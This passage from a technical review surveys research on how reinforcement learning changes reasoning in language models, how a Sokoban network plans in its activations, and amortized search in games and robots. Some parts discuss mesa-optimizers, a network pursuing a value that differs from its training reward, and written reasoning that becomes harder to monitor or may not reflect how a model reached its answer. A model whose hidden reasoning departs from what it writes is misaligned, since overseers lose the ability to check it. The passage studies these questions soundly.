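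Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, which the team used as a sign of backtracking. Adding it to the base model had no such effect. The team repeated the procedure with the distilled model's own activations and got a similar direction, with a cosine similarity to the first of about 0.74 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The direction didn't work simply by raising the score of the word "wait", and it had a much larger effect than random noise.

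This resembles co-option in biology. The base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning made it trigger backtracking. Nobody knows what the direction represents in the base model. It might reflect doubt about the current approach, which would make it part of an evaluator, but Ward and colleagues didn't establish this. The direction was also active in many places where the distilled model didn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is only one component of the mechanism, and they tested only one pair of models.

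### Steering a base model at the right moments

If training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, a base model should improve once something else decides when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their activations, without choosing the categories in advance. For each category, they learned a direction that pushes the base model toward that kind of step. The base model then wrote every token of its solutions to math problems, while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the team used the reasoning model's activations to pick a category and added that category's direction to the base model.

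The table shows accuracy for five of the pairs on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems.

| Reasoning model and its training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
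| R1-Distill-8B, distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B, distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of problems, steering recovered an average of 76 percent of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, though the team steered only 5 to 12 percent of their tokens. It recovered about 11 percent for the other five models, which had all learned from written demonstrations.

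Both the timing and the type of step mattered. In tests on two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap, but choosing the type of step at random cut this to between 20 and 28 percent. Steering at random positions recovered 28 percent with the larger model and made the smaller model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing skills, while distillation teaches new ones. The claim about distillation is less certain, because the method may have failed to find the right directions. Ward and colleagues studied R1-Distill-8B, and both teams found that steering its base model achieved almost nothing. A signal that already exists in the base model can therefore help trigger backtracking in the finished reasoning model, even if the base model lacks the rest of what it needs to backtrack.

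The reasoning model also contributed more than timing, because the team had trained the directions on its next-token choices. They argue that so few directions, applied so rarely, can't carry enough information to supply the answers.

### Which decisions the training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and gave both the base and trained models 120 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for US high-school students. In their main test, the base model wrote the solution but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed.

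| How the model writes its solution | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" as the trained model does | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, borrowing the trained model's token where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Borrowing about 4 percent of tokens recovered nine tenths of the improvement. That is still roughly 250 tokens per solution, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it.

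The rule for "Wait" made things worse because it interrupted sound reasoning as readily as faulty reasoning. A pause helps only when the model has some indication that a check is needed. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, under 3 percent of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were openings or words of reflection, and about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than add a habit of checking, but nobody has worked out what most of the small changes do.

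### Whether the training adds new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of problems that base models and their trained versions solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models solved more with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

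As training continued in one run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the variety of its solutions. Distillation, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts they tested.

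Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the team read solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-math problems that the base model solved, at least one solution had sound reasoning. A base model also assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions, but the team checked this on only two problems.

Some replies changed how success is measured. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. Setlur and colleagues instead changed the training, matching the difficulty of the problems to the response length they allowed. Their model beat its base model even when both had 32 attempts.

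Abdulsalam and colleagues used string puzzles in which they could check every step. Each puzzle is a string of letters, and each rule replaces a group of letters with a single letter. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" shrinks to "a" in two steps. They pretrained a network on single steps, then rewarded it for reducing strings to a target letter within 256 tokens. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one step at a time.

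Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the network solved none of the 32 puzzles in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". When trained instead to imitate its own successful solutions, the network also tried shortcuts, but many more of them were invalid. Imitation copies everything in a successful solution, including steps that broke the rules, whereas GRPO also learns from failures.

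The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. In four groups of 40 problems that were too long for single steps, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut in 7 of 9 circuits, although it had never seen or needed that shortcut in training.

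The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. It then solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90 percent, the model succeeds 35 percent of the time, but repeated attempts would have found the solution in the base model too. With thirty steps, the base model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the trained model 4 percent of the time. No realistic test would find that solution in the base model, even though training did the same thing in both cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving small steps can create long solutions that the base model lacked.

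In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model and the trained model both solved about 61 percent of the AIME problems at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The version that borrowed tokens solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful on problems it rarely solves by itself, because training also made its solutions less varied.

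### When the skills stay separate

A model that has the component skills may still need examples of combining them before reinforcement learning helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had first seen examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the same training didn't help, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

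*OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that after reinforcement learning on separate math skills, models often scored above 69 percent on each but usually failed when a problem required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for models to learn to combine them.

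Abdulsalam and colleagues traced this dependence back to pretraining. The pretraining data contained no finished shortcuts, but the network later learned shortcuts only if the data had included several shortening steps in a row. The same number of shortening steps scattered among other moves didn't work.

These studies weaken the idea that two or three working parts will readily combine. Combining them also requires a starting point, such as an occasional response in which the model applies one skill to the output of another. Language models often have this starting point because they learn from text in which people write down their attempts and corrections. The shortcuts in the letter puzzles show that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, but these procedures aren't searches, because they replace several steps with one and don't compare alternatives.

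### Search in text and search in activations

Even a written search depends on computations that the text doesn't show. When a model writes that 43 is too high, it has already made the comparison in its activations. Ward and colleagues got the strongest effect from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking appeared in the text. Later in Gandhi and colleagues' training, Qwen stopped writing out its evaluations and just listed different attempts until it reached the target.

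The text may also have little effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that a reader can check from reasoning that affects the answer, and concludes that rewarding only final answers guarantees neither. For example, the network could have already made its choice before writing a list of rejected options.

A network could instead search entirely in its activations, comparing options before it writes anything. An ordinary transformer runs a fixed number of layers per token, so writing more can't extend such a search unless the activations carry partial results forward. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra model, notes that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor. According to the commentary, OpenAI believes that written reasoning becomes harder to monitor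 as models become more capable, and that changes to Astra's architecture weren't the cause. Doing more without writing doesn't prove that a model is searching, since it could also have learned better immediate responses.

A model's ability to search in writing is weak evidence of how easily training would build a search within its activations. Pretraining data contain many examples of people trying something, noticing a mistake and going back, and a model can learn that pattern by predicting the next word. But the data don't show which activations would carry out the same steps silently, so gradient descent would have to find them without examples.

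## How planning is laid out inside a network trained end to end

Gradient descent has produced at least one network that plans in its activations, with no written examples to copy. The network is small, plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and has no built-in world model or search procedure. Researchers have worked out much of how it plans, and some of its weights perform more than one part of a search.

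### Separate parts and shared parts

A planner is modular if its predictor, scorer and chooser are separate. DINO-WM is modular, so an engineer can replace its distance formula without changing its predictions. In an entangled planner, changing how it does one of these jobs can also affect another.

End-to-end training adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve one overall result, such as reward. It doesn't require the network to have separate parts. In the 2019 online discussion of the mesa-optimizer paper, one researcher predicted that trained systems would often have broad capabilities without consisting of "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it. Such a system might have no single obvious objective.

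Another participant asked whether a mixed design would be more efficient. If it weren't, developers could use transparency tools to push training toward a design with cleanly separated parts. The first researcher suspected the mixed design would be more efficient, mainly because humans and animals don't seem to have a clean separation, but wasn't sure. Developers might also make systems more interpretable than evolution did, which would favor separate parts.

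Even hand-written planners mix the two to some extent. The chess program Stockfish speeds up its search with specialized rules for finding winning moves. If somebody gave it a new goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, those rules would no longer help.

Sourbut, whose propose-promote-act scheme appeared earlier, argued that an agent's goals, knowledge, planning and ability to act could come from separate systems, but that parts that developed together should work better than an arbitrary mixture, though how much better is hard to say. MuZero is an example, since its value estimates worked well with its usual tree search but badly with breadth-first search.

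### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount for each step, 0.1 in the case of the network described below.

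*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The network has three layers with memory, and each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, in the same layout as the board. To update a square, the network combines the numbers at that square and its neighbors using a small table of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square.

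Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, which gives it nine rounds of computation. It keeps the contents of its channels for the next move, so it doesn't have to restart its planning from scratch. Its final layers output a policy and a value estimate, and training uses the value estimate as a critic.

Guez and colleagues compared this design with others after a billion steps of training. Some of the others had planning built into their structure.

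| Network | Built-in planning structure | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network | None | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Forward simulation | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid layout | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated updates of a value map | 56% |

Built-in planning structure was therefore no advantage here. Giving the DRC more time by making it wait up to ten steps before moving improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. The LSTM without a grid layout didn't improve.

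Guez and colleagues judged planning by how well the agent handled new levels, how much training data it needed and whether it benefited from extra time. They deliberately defined planning by the agent's behavior rather than its inner workings, so their results did not show what the network was computing.

### Finding the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC and used linear probes to look for its plan. The probes tested whether the activations at each square predicted if the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The activations predicted this much better than the board itself did. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

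Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. In specially built levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for the correct move at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long walking route in 90 to 99 percent of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent. Random directions of similar size worked in 4 to 34 percent of cases.

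Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of another DRC and found that many store planned moves directly, so the plan can be read without a probe.

| Type of channel | Number | What activity at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
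| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets |
| Unlabeled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three types make up 59 "path channels". Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This split lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves into a short-term channel.

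To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what some channels had stored and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, since erasing a random 37 path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

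They also edited the channels' activity to change the agent's next move, and counted how often the edit could produce an alternative move.

| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
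| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The team included moves that push one, which lowered the score for those channels. The probes scored lower than the matching channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

### How the network builds a path

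The network extends each path from both ends. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and the target is on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Kernels that respond to the image of the board start the plan at the box, on square 2, and next to the target, on square 5. Other kernels then extend it forward from 2 to 3 and backward from 5 to 4, completing the path.

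A simplified formula describes the update for "push right" along a row:

new R(x) = squash[I(x) + f × R(x − 1) + b × R(x + 1) − c × D(x)]

R(x) is the activity for pushing right from square x, and D(x) is the activity for pushing down from it. I(x) is the contribution from the image of the board. The weights f and b extend the path forward and backward, c lets the two directions suppress each other, and "squash" keeps the result within a fixed range. (The real network has several channels for each direction and multiplies some of these sums together.)

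The weight f encodes the prediction that a box pushed right from square 2 will be on square 3, where the next push begins. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the extension kernels as part of a learned transition model. Separate kernels make a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

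Negative activity stops paths at walls and other boundaries. The same extension kernels carry it back along a path, which removes routes that don't work. If b is 0.6, an activity of 1 on the next square adds 0.6 to the current square's total, and an activity of −1 subtracts 0.6. If every route through that square hits a wall, the negative activity spreads back until another route becomes stronger.

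The team traced this process on one 20 × 20 level. Working backward from the target, the network first extended a path up a corridor and around a corner into a wall. Negative activity then spread back from the wall and weakened the path at the junction where it had taken the wrong turn, and the network found the correct route. When the team forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall.

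They repeated this kind of edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to negative activity. Making the negative activity positive prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activity in those channels has other uses, including helping the network choose between routes.

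The network makes that choice through mutual inhibition between directions active at the same square. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but "down" was slightly stronger and soon suppressed "right". After the team removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a plan for later can persist there.

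Finally, the network converts the box's path into moves for the agent. For example, the agent must stand directly above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies the "push down" activity one square up. The agent-movement channels also find the agent's route to the box. Next-action channels pick out the first move and pass it to the output.

To test this account further, the team tried the network on zigzag levels much larger than those it had trained on. They replaced its output layer with one that fits any board. The network failed on levels more than 15 squares wide because the activity faded as paths grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the channels by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 squares wide.

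The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent movement in each, along with extension kernels and mutual inhibition. This evidence comes from what the channels predict and from patterns in the weights, so it is less direct than the experiments on the first network.

### One set of weights for prediction and value

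The strength of a path also works as a value. Targets contribute positive activity, obstacles contribute negative activity, and the extension kernels carry both along the path. Competing directions then inhibit each other, which favors the stronger one. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity for a direction at a square to an action value, Q(s, a), because that activity helps determine whether the network pushes a box in that direction from that square.

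The same kernels therefore predict where a box can go, by passing positive activity to the next square, and update how good the earlier pushes are, by passing activity back from a target or a wall. TD learning also passes value back from later states to earlier ones, but it does so by changing the estimates during training, whereas this network does it during play with its weights fixed.

The extension kernels also help generate candidates, since extending a path proposes the next push. Deleting them would remove most of the prediction, much of the evaluation and part of the selection step. In DINO-WM, by contrast, an engineer could delete the evaluator and still get predictions.

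The internal value differs from the training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path channels don't represent length. The network still usually picks the shorter route because paths grow about one square per convolution, so a short path tends to connect first and then suppress the alternatives.

To separate the two explanations, the team built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares from a box to a target. They filled in both routes in advance, except for two squares in each. The network chose the longer route, whose straight final stretch reached the target with stronger activity. The six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

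The choice is also arbitrarily biased. In the level with two equally good routes, the network chose "down" because the channels for "down" reinforced themselves more strongly than those for "right". These differences do little harm in Sokoban, but they show that a network can choose plans by a value that differs from the reward it was trained on.

The critic is a separate output that estimates the return, including the penalty for steps. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably estimates the number of steps by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network calculates the critic's value from its plan and chooses between paths by their strength. This may help explain why Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found no representation of each plan's value when they looked for one with a probe. A value spread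 along a path as it forms would be harder to find than one number stored for the whole plan.

### Fewer parts to acquire

The Sokoban network predicts, evaluates and selects, but training didn't have to produce a separate mechanism for each job. Once a kernel that extends a path can carry positive activity, it can also carry negative activity, because it multiplies both by the same weights. This weakens the first premise of the irreducibility argument.

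In the toy model, combining the world model and the evaluator into one mechanism leaves two strengths to develop instead of three. If both start at 0.01, the wait for a working search falls from 99 units to 4.6, the same as if one part had worked from the beginning. This assumes that a mechanism good enough for one job is also good enough for the other. If its strength has to count twice in the product, once for each job, the wait falls only to about 62 units.

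The saving would be smaller if predicting outcomes and evaluating them needed different improvements. Sokoban is probably closer to the case with the larger saving, because a box's possible path and the value of its pushes spread through the same neighboring squares. A household robot might need one kind of knowledge to predict that a vase will break and another to judge how bad that is.

Removal experiments are also harder to interpret when one mechanism does several jobs. Someone who disabled the extension kernels and saw planning fail might conclude that search needs several parts that are useless alone, even though the kernels are a single mechanism.

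### How much the network's design helped

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because its channels have the same layout as the board and each push moves a box to a neighboring square. A convolutional kernel can represent that rule with a few weights and apply it at every square. A network without this layout would have to learn what moving right means separately for different squares, or find another way to share that knowledge between them.

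Guez and colleagues' results support this concern. Their LSTM without a grid layout had memory and repeated computation, as the DRC did, but it solved 74 percent of levels, compared with 99 percent for the DRC. They conclude that arranging memory as a grid contributed significantly in these puzzles. Freeman and colleagues' convolutional predictor had a similar advantage over their fully connected one.

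Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a simplified *Pac-Man*, so the result isn't limited to a single design. But the ResNet is convolutional, like the DRC, and both games take place on grids. Bush and colleagues say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is still an open question.

Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn a different algorithm. The Sokoban network therefore shows that prediction and evaluation can share weights, but gives little evidence of how often they will. In a language model, the state of a problem has no fixed layout like a board's, and one small rule rarely covers every action.

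### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and say it settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present it as a "model organism", a simple case that researchers can study closely. They are slightly more cautious there about the network's objective, which they call "sort of a value function".

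That qualification matters because Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. The network represents something like value in its path channels, but not its preference for short routes, which results from the speed at which paths grow. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger described a mesa-optimizer more loosely as a model "which is itself doing optimization". The network fits this description more easily.

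Whether the network searches is also debatable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a definition of search close to that of internal search and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't meet it. They had not found it representing several plans at once, or any mechanism for comparing plans. The time the network needed to think also didn't match the number of positions a standard search algorithm examined.

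The later study found both missing pieces, at least for a single box. Two routes can be active at once, the strength of each depends on whether it leads to the target or into a wall, and mutual inhibition selects one. This meets the criterion of scoring more than one candidate by predicted outcome before acting, although the network compares routes square by square as they grow instead of scoring each finished plan.

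The case is weaker for whole levels. Sokoban is difficult largely because moving one box can block another, so the order of the pushes matters. The agent sometimes moves one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. It may compare different orders, or it may choose a route for each box by search and settle the order with learned rules.

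## Policies that absorb the results of search

A network trained repeatedly on the moves that a search chose may learn to output those moves directly, without searching. This is called amortized search, and it is the main alternative to the kind of planning the Sokoban network does. As in the toy model, if a policy already performs well without search, the gradient toward learning to search is weak.

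### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which is strong but slow, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate it. The search then uses the improved network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. This makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

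DeepMind used this loop to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play, and then AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a procedure much like MuZero's, except that the tree search uses the actual rules of Go. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Training moves the network's move probabilities p toward π, the probabilities based on how often the simulations tried each move. It also moves the value estimate v toward the game's result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

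Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 0.1, and the search looks further ahead and gives it 0.6. Training raises the network's probability toward 0.6. The next search to reach a similar position will try that move early and can spend most of its simulations on what follows it.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies training a policy on search results as a form of policy iteration. Choosing the action with the highest value improves on a policy by looking one step ahead, and tree search makes the same kind of improvement by looking several steps ahead. In Go, the loop of search and training can start from random weights because the rules supply a perfect world model and the result of a finished game is correct however badly both sides played.

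### Strength with and without the search

If the policy absorbed everything that search finds, removing search after training would not weaken the program. Researchers measure the loss in strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of the time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares play with and without search for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the same comparison for a program trained on a small budget.

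| Program | Policy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations) | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess, 400 simulations) | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| 2026 small-budget program (chess, 100,000 simulations) | 1,658 | 3,251 |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings come from the same tournament, so the other rows are useful only for the difference between their two columns.

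AlphaGo Zero's policy absorbed enough from search that, playing without it, the policy rated almost as high as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over many machines. But it was 2,130 points below the same network with search. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that it would win about one game in 200,000 against that network. The gap persisted through 40 days of training because a better policy also makes the search better. But extra search has diminishing returns. In the 2026 program, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 points.

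### Learning chess from an engine's scores

In a paper that first appeared as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a search a network could absorb in one go. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

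They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, code runs the network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score. Like DQN, this method compares action values without predicting any positions, so it isn't internal search unless the network itself carries out something like search.

The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range. It solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

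Against other programs, the model's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Humans resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and the model's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. In their tournament, Stockfish, given the same time limit as when it produced the training data, was rated 2711, about 400 points above the model.

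Some of the model's weaknesses come from choosing each move without a plan. Stockfish's scores treated a forced mate in three moves and one in five as equally certain wins, so the network's training did not favor the quicker one. The model could start one winning sequence, switch to another on the next move and eventually fail to win. To address this, the team let the "searchless" player use Stockfish's search in some winning positions. When the model rated all five of its best moves at least 99 percent winning and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

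Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. The ratings used to support that label come from fast online games and matches between programs. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, which Miłosz et al. think would be needed to settle such a claim.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on the move probabilities from Leela's search. The policy was rated 2374, against 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, and used about a fiftieth of the computation per move.

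A policy trained to imitate a search may still play poorly without one. A move into a complicated position can work for a player that will search again next turn, but might lose for one that can't. The policy's own mistakes also lead to positions that the search seldom reached, so the training data cover them poorly. Miłosz and colleagues addressed both problems by training a Chessformer policy further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles with a forced mate in four rose from 77 to 81 percent, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Training on puzzles alone improved tactics more but lowered playing strength by about 260 Elo points.

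### Skipping the search in learned world models

Researchers have recently tried the same substitution in planners that work from camera images. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) started with a trained LeWorldModel, whose usual planner tests 9,000 action sequences for each plan. They left its encoder unchanged and trained a small network to output the next action from the features of the current and goal images and the number of steps left. The training examples came from recordings, in which any later moment can serve as the goal and the recorded action is the correct output.

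| Task | Policy | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 100% | 84.0% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 99.7% | 70.3% |

The policy took less than a hundredth of the search's time per decision. Over whole episodes the speedup was smaller, about 38-fold in the two rooms and 8-fold on arm reaching. The comparison also favored the policy by giving it a new image after every action, while the search carried out 25 actions between images.

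*INTACT* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder, the world model and the policy together. In the main test, its policy also carried out 25 actions between observations, so more frequent feedback doesn't explain its results. The table gives averages over the same four tasks.

| How the system plans | Candidates | Time per plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without the policy | 9,000 | 1,650 ms | 80.9% |
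| Search starting from the policy's plan | 9,000 | 1,480 ms | 94.6% |
| Policy alone | 0 | 4–5 ms | 95.6% |
| Policy, then a small search around its plan | 384 | 203 ms | 96.6% |

INTACT's policy plans by choosing a block of five actions, having the world model predict the result, and choosing the next block from that prediction. It uses a world model without an evaluator or any comparison. The small search raised success by a point here, but lowered it from 91.2 to 90.5 percent when one encoder served all four tasks.

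INTACT did worse on longer tasks. Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, retested it with goals up to 75 steps away. On the block-pushing task at 75 steps, INTACT succeeded 6 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for DINO-WM's search. Their own search-free policy, HIJP, reached 42 percent, so INTACT's low success rate wasn't due to a general limit on planning without search. HIJP also cut total planning time by a factor of 1.9 to 16.5 relative to LeWorldModel's search.

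These policies learned from recorded actions, not from the search's choices. A policy that imitated LeWorldModel's search would be very unlikely to beat it by 30 points. The search they replaced also scores plans by feature distance, which often ranks them badly. So the experiments show that a policy can replace a planner, but not that it can do as well as a good search. *LeFlow* (2026) combines parts of both approaches by having a trained network propose whole paths toward the goal and the world model check them.

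### Direct and amortized optimization

An essay on AI alignment calls the two approaches direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer searches afresh for the best action in each new state s. An amortized optimizer does its work beforehand, on a large set of solved cases. Training looks for

the parameters θ that minimize the average difference between π_θ(s) and the solution for s

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ. Afterwards, each new case takes only one run of the policy.

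Amortizing pays off when enough cases come up. Nguyen and colleagues' policy took about 20 minutes to train and saved about 10 seconds per episode in the two-room task, so it made up for its training time after roughly 120 episodes. (This leaves out the cost of recording the examples, which the world model needed anyway.)

A direct optimizer can use extra time on a hard case, as AlphaGo Zero does when it runs more simulations. An amortized optimizer gives the same answer however much time it has, and the quality of that answer depends on how well the training cases cover the new case. AlphaZero combines the two by using an amortized policy to propose moves and a direct search to check them.

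In the discussion below the essay, its writer listed three conditions that favor direct planning: discrete actions, predictable results, and a way to reject bad branches early. Chess and Go meet all three. For robots, small prediction errors grow quickly over the course of a plan, so reacting to new observations can work better than planning further ahead. This fits the results above, where removing search greatly reduced performance in board games but often did not reduce it in the robot tasks.

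### Compression and compute

Researchers disagree about which kind of optimizer is more likely to result from training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is a way to compress a complicated policy. Suppose the cleaning robot works in a building with 1,000 junctions, each with three exits, and has to go from any junction to any other. A table of the right exit for every start and destination has about a million entries, while a map of where each exit leads has 3,000, and a short search procedure can use the map to find the right exits. If training tends to produce simple solutions, it should be more likely to produce the map and the search procedure than the table.

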